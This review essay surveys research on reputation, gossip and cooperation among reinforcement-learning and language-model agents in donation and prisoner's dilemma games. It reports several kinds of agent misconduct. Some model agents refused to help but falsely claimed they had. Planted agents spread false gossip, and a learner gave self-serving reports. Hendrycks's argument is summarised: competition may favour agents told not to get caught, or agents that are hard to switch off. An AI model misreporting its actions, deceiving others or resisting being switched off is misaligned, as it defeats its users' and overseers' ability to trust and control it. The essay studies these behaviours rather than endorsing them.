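In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) gave learning agents a predefined judging rule. Song and colleagues report that the agents used stern judging, and that predefined rules of this kind promoted fairness as well as cooperation.

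*Bottom-up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren et al., 2025) presents LR2, a method that puts reputation directly into the reward. In the version that Song and colleagues tested, a learner's reward is half of its payoff plus the other half multiplied by its reputation among its neighbours. If two agents help each other, each earns a payoff of 2, which becomes a reward of 2 for an agent with a reputation of 1 and a reward of 1 for an agent with a reputation of 0.

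Song and colleagues object that the formula also magnifies losses. An agent that helps and gets nothing back loses 1, which the formula counts in full if the agent's reputation is 1 but as only 0.5 if its reputation is 0. Unreturned help is common while learners are still working out whom to trust, so the formula most discourages well-regarded agents when they are most needed. Once help is usually returned, the formula favours them.

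Two other studies from 2026 let reputation alter the learning process itself. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, place 40,000 Q-learners on a grid, where each plays a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. An agent explores more when its reputation is below its neighbours' average and less when it is above. With a baseline exploration rate of 10 per cent and the model's strongest reputation effect, an agent explores 29 per cent of the time if its reputation is below that average by half the reputation scale, and 3.5 per cent of the time if it is above by the same amount.

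Li and colleagues had agents explore more when their reputation was bad than when it was good. The idea is that an agent with a bad reputation has little to lose by trying cooperation, whereas a random defection would damage a good one. Cooperation increased with this bias and decreased when the bias was reversed. It increased further when cooperating raised a low reputation more than usual and defecting lowered a high one more than usual. Cooperation was most vulnerable at intermediate baseline rates of exploration.

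But part of these agents' reward comes from reputation itself. Before weighting, a perfect reputation counts for as much as the highest payoff in the game, which an agent gets by defecting against four cooperators. Each agent bases its choice only on its own last action, so it cannot treat neighbours with good and bad reputations differently. When the weight on reputation was intermediate, cooperators with good reputations and defectors with bad ones coexisted in a checkerboard pattern. With a larger weight, almost all agents cooperated. That seems unsurprising when agents are rewarded directly for a good reputation, and it is little evidence of whether partners' reactions alone would sustain cooperation.

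Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation*, use reputation to set how much weight a learner gives to others' payoffs. Their 10,000 agents also play a prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours on a grid. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one agent defects, it gets 1 + t and the cooperator gets −t, where t is the temptation. Each agent's reward is a mixture of its own payoff and its neighbours' average payoff, and the weight on the neighbours' payoff equals their average reputation.

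At every speed of reputation change that Zhao and colleagues tested, the population could reach full cooperation as long as t was at most 0.42. At somewhat higher values, it collapsed abruptly into full defection. At t = 0.47, some runs ended with nobody cooperating and others with about 80 per cent cooperating, depending on the random starting conditions. Near the threshold, cooperation sometimes fell almost to zero and recovered only after about 100,000 steps. Cooperation also required slow learning and a high γ, because fast learners overwrote their experience before the benefits of cooperation had built up.

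The mixed reward explains much of this. When an agent surrounded by cooperators defects at t = 0.42, it raises its own payoff by 0.42 and lowers its neighbours' average payoff by 1.42/4 = 0.355. Defecting therefore raises its immediate reward only if the neighbours' average reputation is below about 0.54. A few defections lower reputations, so nearby agents give less weight to one another's payoffs and defect more. Because a good reputation makes neighbours less selfish in this model, the cooperation it produces does not show that selfish agents would find a good reputation worth having.

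### Learning how to judge

Agents that use image scoring or the leading eight are given a definition of good conduct. Song and colleagues try to let agents learn one for themselves. In their method, COOPER, each agent keeps a private opinion of every other agent, on a scale from −1 to 1 and starting at 0. One part of the agent's program combines the agent's opinions with those of its neighbours in a social network. Another revises the agent's opinion of a partner after they meet, using their last two interactions. A third uses the opinions to choose an action.

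All three parts learn together from the payoffs of the game. This is difficult because opinions are useful only if actions depend on them, but actions can't sensibly depend on opinions that are still arbitrary. Song and colleagues deal with this by changing the order of events during training. In play, an agent acts before it revises its opinion of the partner, but in training the program recalculates the choice using the revised opinion, so it can use the payoff to correct how the agent judges and acts together.

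The first tests put one reinforcement learner among nine agents with fixed rules. In one test, the nine refused everyone by default and helped only partners whose reputation was above 0.5. Each act of cooperation raised a reputation by 0.25. Without the learner, these agents would have kept refusing. The learner found that it could earn their help by cooperating consistently. When it was in a well-connected position, its good opinion of those who helped in return spread to others, and they began to help one another.

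In a mixed group, the learner cooperated reliably with agents that would otherwise have turned against it, and slightly less with two agents that helped unconditionally. Song and colleagues suggest that it didn't fully exploit those two because the others would have found out.

When all ten agents were learners, COOPER produced more cooperation than LR2 or PPO, a standard learning algorithm without reputations. PPO learners ended up defecting. The comparison with LR2 used an easy game, in which the recipient of help gained five times what the helper gave up, because LR2 did poorly in harder ones. In other experiments, the recipient gained b = 0.5 and the helper gave up c = 0.3, a ratio of only 1.67. COOPER did best in networks with a few highly connected agents and worst when every agent was connected to every other. In a more complicated game where agents collect coloured coins on a small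 grid, the improvement was moderate.

The rules that emerged do not look much like the leading eight. In fully connected groups, learners tended to refuse partners with whom they had previously cooperated and to help those they had previously refused. This seems closer to taking turns than to judging character. In networks with hubs, agents with few connections helped in almost every situation except after mutual cooperation, when they helped only some of the time. It therefore isn't clear that a stranger could use learned opinions to predict an agent's conduct.

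Besides payoffs, COOPER's learners receive a penalty for straying from their neighbours' average opinion, which helps them to agree. The program passes on their actual opinions, so nobody can lie. These built-in features remove two of the main problems with private reputations, disagreement and dishonest gossip, before learning starts. Cooperation fell considerably when Song and colleagues removed the part that processes gossip, and it never emerged when they removed the part that learns from direct experience.

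### Tracing an action through other agents' opinions

Lin and colleagues argue that ordinary learning methods fail because actions lead to rewards too indirectly. Suppose Ann helps Ben. Ben reports on her, his report changes her reputation, and Carol later helps her more. Helping Ann may also change Carol's own reputation, and so how others treat Carol. An ordinary learner sees only a payoff that arrives much later, mixed with the effects of everyone else's actions.

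The reciprocity gradient method calculates how a small change in an agent's donation affects the reports about her, her reputation and the donations she later receives. It can do this because donations and reports can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose Ann gives 0.1 more, which raises her reputation by 0.05 and leads Carol to give her 0.04 more. A donation is worth three times its size to the recipient, so Ann gains 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, which is 0.02 more than she gave. The method adds up such effects along all the paths by which Ann's action can affect her own payoff. A method that only compares payoffs would need many trials to detect a gain of 0.02.

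To do this, Ann has to know how Ben reports and how Carol responds to reputations. She estimates both by fitting a model of each agent to that agent's public behaviour. She then practises against these models, returns to the real agents for new observations, and repeats the process. Her reward is only her payoff in the donation game, with no bonus for a good reputation.

In the main experiment, one learner faced two agents with fixed rules, one that never helped and one that helped more when its own reputation and its partner's were both high. The learner decided how much to give and what to report about others, and it reached 99 per cent of the payoff in a full-cooperation benchmark. It did just as well whether it estimated the other agents' rules or had direct access to them. LR2 and TD3, a standard method, both learned to give almost nothing to anyone. In groups of 5 to 30 agents, a learner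 that faced agents using stern judging reached 93 to 95 per cent of the benchmark.

Part of this success came from meeting the same agents again. When each pair met only once in each role, so that a learner could benefit only through third parties, its payoff fell from 99 to 79 per cent of the benchmark. The learner still adjusted its donations to its partners' reputations, but it began to give the same report about everyone. An accurate report mainly helps others, and without repeated meetings the learner had much less to gain from influencing the agents it reported on.

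The learner's earlier reports were also self-interested. The partially cooperative agent helped more when its own reputation was high, so the learner had a reason to praise it. In another experiment, an agent gave generously while its reputation was good and withdrew when it was not, and the learner again found how to use its reports to its advantage. A population that relied on such reports would receive whatever reports benefited the learner most, and these would match an honest assessment only if honesty happened to benefit it most.

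The largest assumption in these experiments is that everyone else's rules stay fixed. The learner finds a good reply to an existing population, and Lin and colleagues do not show that a population of such learners would come to cooperate. A good reply also need not be cooperative. In a prisoner's dilemma version, the learner faced two agents who used stern judging. It learned to tell partners apart by their reputations, and it sometimes defected against those in good standing, because they would cooperate and defecting against a cooperator earns the highest payoff in the game.

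## Populations of language-model agents

A reinforcement learner starts with no information about reputation and has to discover its value by trial and error. A language model is a program that continues text, trained on text that includes a great deal about promises, gossip and cheating, and even textbook discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Training adjusts billions of numbers called weights. An agent built on such a model chooses its actions using these weights, which stay fixed while it plays, and a prompt, which is text describing its situation and the decision it has to make.

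A language-model agent can still change its behaviour because its prompt can change. The program that runs the game may add a log of the agent's past dealings to the prompt, which allows something like individual learning. It may ask the agent to write down a strategy, then include that strategy in the prompt for every later decision. It may also show new agents the strategies of successful agents to imitate. New agents usually rewrite the strategies they copy, in ways that depend on the model's training. Unlike in most evolutionary models, new strategies in these populations are therefore not random variations.

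### Strategies handed down in writing

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied a donation game in which a donor can give any part of its holdings and the recipient gets double that amount. Twelve agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. In each round, half are donors and half are recipients, and they swap roles for the next. Each agent writes a one-sentence strategy before the first round. After the last round, the six richest agents go on to the next generation, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own. A run lasts ten generations. Each generation plays the game twice, so that every agent is a recipient in the last round of one game.

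A donor sees how much its recipient gave in the previous round, how much the receiver of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. It can therefore excuse an agent for giving little to someone who had given little, as the leading eight rules for judging reputations do. Vallinder and Hughes write that no two agents meet twice, but this can't be strictly true, because agents that swap roles every round have only six possible partners in 12 rounds. The repeat meetings probably matter little, since the prompt includes no record of an agent's own earlier dealings.

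The measure of cooperation is the agents' average final holdings. Gifts compound, so this measure rises much faster than generosity. The figures below assume that every donor gives the same share of its holdings in every round.

| Share given | Average final holdings |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

All 12 agents in a run used the same model. Across five runs per model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average holdings, followed by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and then OpenAI's GPT-4o. Only Claude's average improved over the generations. In each model's best run, the share given rose by an average of 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. A representative Claude strategy from the first generation opened with a gift of 40 per cent, and one from the tenth opened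 with 62 per cent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 20 and 6 per cent.

Runs of the same model also differed. Claude's agents became more cooperative in three of five runs. The first generation gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average in those runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society that starts below some threshold of cooperation ends in mutual refusal. Five runs can't establish this, but it would fit the theory, since a good record is useful only if enough donors respond to it. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then collapsed, and all five GPT-4o runs declined.

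Selection seems to explain only part of Claude's improvement. An agent survives by being richer than others in its group, and a donor who gives up 10 units gives a rival 20. Generous agents can end up richer only if donors favour recipients with generous records. In the best Claude run, selection favoured increasingly generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. But Claude's newcomers often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's newcomers often gave less. Vallinder and Hughes did not test this tendency against a fixed set of partners. If the tendency is real, some of the improvement came from how Claude rewrites advice, and might have happened even with survivors picked at random.

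When donors could see only the recipient's last gift, cooperation among Claude's agents increased less, and cooperation among Gemini's no longer improved. In another version, donors could also spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's agents did this in 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up somewhat richer than without the option. Gemini's did it in 14.29 per cent and ended up much poorer.

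### Hiding the last round

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that Vallinder and Hughes looked for cooperation in a game where it is not an equilibrium. A selfish agent that knows which round is the last gives nothing in it, because nobody can reward the gift afterwards. It then has no reason to protect its record in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Vallinder and Hughes had tried to prevent this reasoning by not telling the agents how many rounds there would be, since an agent that thinks another round is likely enough can gain by protecting its record.

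Hiding the number of rounds stops agents from reasoning backwards from the last one, but selection can still favour strategies that stop giving near the end, because the prompt states the current round. Suppose an agent that usually gives half its holdings happened to write a strategy that gives nothing from round 12 on. It would end one of its two games with twice as much, so newcomers would be more likely to read its strategy. Ten generations of 12 agents were probably too few for this to happen. One tenth-generation Claude strategy instead calls for larger gifts in the last 14 per cent of rounds, the opposite of what a selfish agent would do. The agents could not apply this clause because they did not know when the game would end, but it suggests that Claude did not give purely to gain future rewards.

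### Gossip between strangers

Zhu and colleagues study whether selfish agents can cooperate without a central record. In their donation game, agents alternate between donor and recipient and never meet the same partner twice. The researchers first work out when cooperation can be an equilibrium.

| Length of the game | Who learns what a donor did | Can cooperation be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
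| Known last round | Everyone | No |
| No last round | Only the two partners | No |
| No last round | Everyone | Yes, if γ is at least c/b |
| No last round | The recipient, who reports it to everyone | Yes, if γ is at least c/b and agents act on the reports |

The condition on γ, the weight on future rewards, is essentially the one Geng and colleagues found for reinforcement learners under the leading eight. With the payoffs in the running example, the threshold is one third. But universal refusal is an equilibrium in all four cases, so we can't predict from theory alone what a population of language models will do.

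In Zhu and colleagues' system, ALIGN, the recipient sends everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, which vary in approval or disapproval. Each agent can read all the messages and remembers its own dealings. It is instructed to pursue its own long-term interest and writes notes on how to do so. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no last round and γ was 0.99.

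| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model, though the averages for Gemini and Qwen come from five runs that differed widely. Zhu and colleagues classify the first four as chat models, which answer directly, and the last four as reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. They conclude that stronger reasoning makes cooperation more responsive to incentives. The two groups have similar averages in the right-hand column, 87 and 85 per cent, but they differ when cooperating isn't in an agent's interest. Without gossip, all four reasoning models refused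 to help every time, while two of the chat models sometimes helped. In games with a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip, but some chat models kept helping at high rates.

The division into chat and reasoning models is somewhat doubtful, because Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct are general instruction-following models. The best comparison is between the two modes of DeepSeek-V3.1, which both refused every time without gossip and nearly always helped when gossip was available. The choice of model seems to matter at least as much as whether it reasons first. However, the reasoning models responded more consistently to γ and were more likely to criticise a donor who refused. Most chat models commented on refusals neutrally.

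Zhu and colleagues then added agents designed to take advantage of the others. One always refused to help and never sent messages. The others gradually stopped helping it as reports accumulated. In another test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars, because they compared public messages with their own experience and discounted the false ones. When donors could report on themselves, the stronger reasoning models stayed cooperative and honest. Weaker models sometimes refused to help but claimed they had, which eventually lowered their payoffs.

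The form of the gossip also mattered. When agents could send only a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the prompt specified which meant good. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than with full messages. A sentence can both describe an act and judge it, so the agents don't each have to work out what a refusal means.

*Gossip Agents*, by Wu, varies how far gossip travels among reinforcement learners whose neighbours change from one step to the next. Each agent keeps an opinion of every other agent and repeatedly replaces it with the average opinion within a certain distance. If one agent rates a cheat −1 and three neighbours have no opinion, scored as 0, all four move to −0.25, so the warning spreads but weakens. The averaging distance affected cooperation both in a prisoner's dilemma and in a game where agents pick apples that stop growing back if they take too many.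 However, reputation directly changes these learners' rewards, which weakens the evidence in the same way as in Li and colleagues' experiments. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) gives language-model agents reputations based on direct dealings and gossip, and lets them form or cut links with one another.

### When records hardly helped

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found reputation much less effective. They compared several ways to help selfish agents cooperate, using six models and four games. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, a trust game in which both players choose at once, a three-player game of contributing to a common pool, and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other's price. Unlike Vallinder and Hughes, they tested different models together.

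A score of 0 in the table means agents earned what they would get if everyone defected, and 1 means what they would get if everyone cooperated.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One encounter, no records | 0.07 |
| New partner each round, partner's recent record shown | 0.32 |
| Same, with the records of the partner's past partners too | 0.23 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 |
| A mediator acts for players who delegate to it | 0.70 |
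| Players can agree on binding payments | 0.80 |

In theory, full cooperation is possible in all of these arrangements except the first, given enough information and a high enough chance of another round. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator and loses 1 in every later round if cooperation stops. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, the expected future loss is 4, so a selfish player should cooperate if it expects others to punish defection.

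The agents did not use records as the theory assumes. They defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the last round, so bad records had consequences. But the agents were less likely to cooperate with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. In the reasons the agents gave, Tewolde and colleagues found many references to uncertainty about what the partner would do, but none to returning help.

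In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, agents cooperated more when they saw fewer past rounds. Adding the records of past partners, which an agent needs to recognise a justified refusal, lowered the average score from 0.32 to 0.23. The extra information didn't appear to help, but the drop is too small compared with the reported uncertainty to conclude that it did harm. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may have difficulty with long histories.

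### Why the two results differ

Game length probably doesn't explain the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues. Their agents gave future rewards a weight of 0.99, while Tewolde and colleagues' agents faced an 80 per cent chance of another round, but both values are high enough for cooperation. The games were also similar in length. The scores in the gossip experiments imply that each agent made four decisions as a donor, and an 80 per cent chance of continuing gives five rounds on average. Records also worked better in *CoopEval* when another round was less likely, which an explanation based on game length would not predict.

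The form of the information is a more likely explanation. An agent in the gossip experiments reads a message that praises or criticises its partner, whereas one in *CoopEval* reads a list of past actions and has to judge them itself. Judging them is difficult, and models may disagree. The gossip experiment with 1s and 0s supports this explanation, because cooperation fell when the messages expressed less judgement of the partner. The difficulty of judging actions would also explain why longer lists didn't help.

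The mix of models may matter just as much. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Suppose a share d of agents cooperate only with those that cooperated last time, and the rest ignore records. With an 80 per cent chance of another round, cooperating raises an agent's expected total payoff only if 0.8 × 2d is greater than 1, so d has to be above 0.625. If six models each ran an equal number of agents, at least four of the models would have to respond to records this way. Agents that all run on the same model tend to respond in the same way, so if that model rewards good records, every agent benefits from having one.

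The choice of models might also contribute, but the two studies used different models, so their results can't separate the effect of the models from that of the design. Testing Zhu and colleagues' gossip setup in a population of mixed models could help separate them. If cooperation stayed high, the form of the information would be the more likely explanation.

### Models from different companies

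Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested models from three companies separately, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without reputations. The test follows a method by Willis and colleagues, in which each model writes 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). A program then plays the strategies against one another. In a simulated population of 12, agents that earn more are more likely to be copied, until all 12 have the same attitude.

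The models were GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with three styles of prompt. When the population started with four agents of each attitude, cooperation was the most common final outcome in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggression took over in 2 to 27 per cent of simulations, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and one action in ten went wrong, aggression took over in 52 to 77 per cent of simulations, around the 67 per cent expected by chance. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model overall, although GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment.

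These results show whether the cooperative strategies a model writes earn more than its aggressive ones. They don't directly measure how cooperative the model is, because the prompt specifies each strategy's attitude. A model could appear cooperative because it is bad at writing aggressive strategies. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, the aggressive ones earned 91 per cent as much as the cooperative ones, up from 61 per cent. Aggression then took over in 23 per cent of simulations, up from 2 per cent.

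*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the test with models from four Chinese companies. From the balanced start with the standard prompt, aggression took over in 1 per cent of simulations for Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Chinese models averaged 5 per cent, the same as the Western models, so individual companies differed more than the two groups did. Cooperation was the most common outcome in only six of 12 combinations, but this rose to nine when another model translated the written strategies into code. Because the count depends partly on the translator, small differences between countries or companies are hard to interpret.

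Larger populations may behave differently. Zúñiga Bolívar cites later work by Willis and colleagues in which hundreds of agents copied one another and newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. It isn't clear whether population size or the way agents copied each other explains the difference. Horibe and Toyokawa return to the donation game in *Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model* to study how diverse strategies and cooperation develop together.

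### Group labels and personal records

Agents may also cooperate because they see others do it. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then asked each agent to make further one-off decisions and measured favouritism as the points it gave to its own group's member minus the points it gave to the other group's member.

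Earlier studies found strong favouritism based on labels alone, but their agents gave away points they could not keep. When Chen let agents keep points, the label had a much smaller effect. For most models, what agents had seen in the first ten rounds then had a larger effect.

| Model | Effect of label, giving is free | Effect of label, giving is costly | Added effect of history, giving is costly |
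|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.2 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

To find out why history mattered, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. When the logs showed groups treating each other equally, favouritism almost disappeared. When they showed members of the agent's own group favouring the other group, the agent did too. All 15 OpenAI models responded this way, which suggests that they were copying observed behaviour and had no particular preference for their own group.

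This also makes the results for GPT-6 Astra less reassuring. Astra's agents nearly always split points equally, so agents in an all-Astra population saw no favouritism to copy. But Astra responded strongly when Chen gave it an invented history of groups favouring their own members. Testing a model only with copies of itself may therefore miss biases that would appear in a population of different models.

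Personal records could outweigh group labels. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and a member of the other group had been generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the generous one, while the four smallest favoured their own group. The size of the effect of personal records depended on the wording of the prompt, and for GPT-4.1 mini the effect disappeared under a plainer wording.

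Sharing a model could also lead agents to cooperate. An agent that knows its partner decides in much the same way might treat its own choice as evidence of what the partner will choose. If choosing to help raises its estimate of the chance of receiving help by σ, helping seems worthwhile when σb exceeds c, the same condition that Alger and Weibull derived for agents that tend to meet their own type. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested this by telling models how similar their partners were. The models differed widely in how they reacted, but the kind of data behind the similarity score made little or no difference. When models instead judged similarity by reading another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it as very similar to their own. An exploiter might therefore gain their trust just by writing in a familiar style.

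### Telling incentives from habits

An agent that helps because a good record brings rewards should stop when nobody can reward it. If it keeps helping, its behaviour probably comes from training or from copying others. A simple test is whether the agent still helps in the last round of a game whose length it knows.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against partners that followed a script. Three older models, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, behaved in the last round much as they had before it. Newer models that reason before answering varied from continued cooperation to regular defection in the last round. A partner that knows which model it is facing could exploit one that keeps cooperating, or defect just before one that doesn't.

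Each model also received a description of its partner's reputation before the game. The older models cooperated 58.5 per cent of the time with partners described as cooperative and 33.4 per cent with those described as competitive. The description was supposedly based on a questionnaire and was unrelated to how the partner then played. It had a much larger effect on GPT-4o than on the other two, which adjusted more to the partner's actual conduct. Responding to reputation therefore does not always show good judgement, because an agent can give a label too much weight when it has better evidence.

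De Melo and colleagues also used a game in which cooperating is best for the player whatever the partner does. The newer models cooperated almost every time, but the older ones did not. The older models did not reliably work out what would benefit them, so some of their apparent caution towards partners with bad reputations may have been a learned reaction to the description.

By these tests, the reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments most resemble calculating agents. They refused to help when there was no gossip, helped when there was, and mostly refused again when the game had a known end. In trust-game terms, they behave like exploitative types that protect their reputation while it is useful. GPT-4o looks more like an agent with a conscience in *CoopEval*, where it cooperated about half the time in most of the single encounters. But it gave away less and less in Vallinder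 and Hughes's experiment, so its cooperation seems to be a habit that depends on the prompt rather than a lasting preference.

In *CoopEval*'s single encounters, this habit left GPT-4o with a score of −0.13, less than it would have earned if everyone had defected. When Tewolde and colleagues let more successful models replace less successful ones, GPT-4o disappeared and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. When the same partners met repeatedly, the same process raised the average from 0.59 to 0.99. They couldn't run this test for reputation because each agent's partners kept changing, so it remains unclear whether selection would favour models that respond well to records.

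## When users choose which AI agents spread

In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, a program replaced less successful models with more successful ones. Outside the laboratory, people do this when a company adopts an AI agent that made money for a competitor, developers build on designs that sold well, or investors fund whatever attracts customers. Selection can also act on the users, because people whose agents earn them more may attract imitators, who copy both their choice of agent and how they treat others.

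### Why competition might favour fewer constraints

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour AI agents with weak moral constraints. Natural selection acts on anything, living or not, that varies, as long as later versions resemble earlier ones and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions because companies adapt them to different tasks, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers prefer some to others.

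Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it sometimes finds a profitable violation that the first has to pass up. Say the first earns its users 10 a month and the second earns them 11. If the number of users grows in proportion to these earnings, the second agent can go from 1 per cent of users to half in about four years.

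Hendrycks adds that an agent may spread because it merely appears useful, or because its users find it hard to switch off. He doubts that reputation will protect people for long. Reputation restrains an agent only while people have something to offer it, and a far more capable agent might need a good reputation only among other AIs. In the donation game, reputation sustains help when qb exceeds c. If human help is worth less to an agent than c, this condition fails even when everybody sees everything the agent does.

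*The Selfish Machine* replies that the selection is done by intelligent people with foresight, who can select for docility and obedience. Even a ruthless market might then not favour selfish AI. The paper accepts that AIs which reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) reports that the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have now joined the dispute.

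The reply is convincing for agents that would cheat their own users, since nobody wants to buy one, but less so for agents that cheat other people on their users' behalf. Whether those agents spread depends on how their victims respond, which the comparison between 10 and 11 leaves out. If partners can tell that the second agent may cheat and take 15 per cent of their business elsewhere, it earns its users about 9.4, less than the 10 the first agent earns.

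### A constraint as a visible commitment

Ao and Wu build this response into a model. In it, people deal with one another through AI agents, and each person can choose an agent that cannot defect. Partners see which agent each person has chosen. Ao and Wu point to Agent2Agent, a communication standard for AI agents in which each agent publishes a card listing its provider, version and capabilities. The card does not certify what the agent will refuse to do, so full visibility is still an assumption.

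Randomly matched partners play a prisoner's dilemma once. Mutual cooperation gives each partner R = 3, and mutual defection gives each P = 1. If only one defects, the defector gets T = 5 and the cooperator gets S = 0. A share x of the population are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at 6 because they get a bonus from it, now m = 3. The bonus, like a conscience, does not count as material payoff. The rest of the population are selfish, and types are hidden.

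If a conditional cooperator expects her partner to cooperate with probability h, she values cooperating at 6h and defecting at 5h + (1 − h). She cooperates if h is at least one half, or in general

(P − S)/(R + m − T + P − S).

Selfish people always defect, so h cannot be higher than x. If 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators and there is no AI, everybody defects and earns 1.

Now let each person choose between the constrained AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained one, which can also defect. A conditional cooperator who has kept the unconstrained AI will cooperate with a partner whose AI is constrained, because she values mutual cooperation at 6 and exploiting him at 5. The first person to adopt the constrained AI therefore gets cooperation from every conditional cooperator she meets. She values this at 6x on average, compared with 1 if she does not adopt. She adopts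 if x is above one sixth, or in general

(P − S)/(R + m − S).

The constrained AI thus makes cooperation possible when x is between one sixth and one half, where hidden preferences alone could not.

Not every conditional cooperator adopts the constrained AI. Those who keep the unconstrained AI already cooperate with adopters, so another adopter gains only when she meets a conditional cooperator who has not adopted. Compared with mutual defection, she gets 5 more from each such meeting and 1 less from each meeting with a selfish person. At x = 0.4, her expected gains and losses are equal when 70 per cent of conditional cooperators have adopted.

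Selfish people keep the unconstrained AI, which earns them 2.12 on average at this point. The constrained one would earn them 1.2.

### How the constrained AI loses its users

At x = 0.4, the constrained AI raises the average payoff of both types above 1. But selfish people gain more, because they get 5 whenever they meet an adopter, so x slowly falls. The table shows this decline.

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them using the constrained AI | Their average material payoff | Selfish people's payoff |
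|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 20 per cent, conditional cooperators earn less than they would if nobody used the constrained AI. Some still adopt it because they care about cooperation itself. At one sixth, the last adopters give it up, everybody defects, and selection stops.

Without the constrained AI, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 per cent, and chance or persuasion would have needed to raise it by only 10 percentage points to make cooperation possible without any technology. After the constrained AI has appeared and disappeared, the share would have to rise by 33 points.

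A stronger wish to cooperate makes the decline worse. If m is 9 instead of 3, conditional cooperators keep adopting the constrained AI until they make up only one twelfth of the population.

Hendrycks also expects constrained systems to lose, but because the constraint puts them at a disadvantage from the start. In Ao and Wu's model, people adopt the AI because of its constraint, and it fails only once too few people are left who want what it offers.

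### Hidden constraints, leaky constraints and refusal

If partners have only a probability ρ of seeing which AI a person uses, she gains less cooperation by using the constrained one. With these payoffs, the adoption cutoff rises to 1/(6ρ), as long as ρ is above one third. At ρ = 0.5, people stop using the constrained AI when conditional cooperators fall to 33 per cent of the population, so twice as many of them remain as under full visibility. In the trust game, visibility helped trustworthy agents because first movers could refuse to deal with exploiters. Here selfish people defect whatever they see, and visibility harms conditional cooperators by giving them a reason to make a commitment that others exploit.

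A constraint that sometimes fails has the opposite effect. Suppose that with probability ε an adopter regains the freedom to defect, and her partner can't tell when this happens. She can then sometimes exploit a conditional cooperator who trusted the constraint, or avoid being exploited by a selfish partner. This makes the AI more attractive, so people keep using it longer. At ε = 0.2, the cutoff falls from 16.7 to 14.3 per cent, and selection removes more conditional cooperators before it stops. The result holds only for fairly small failure rates, here below one third.

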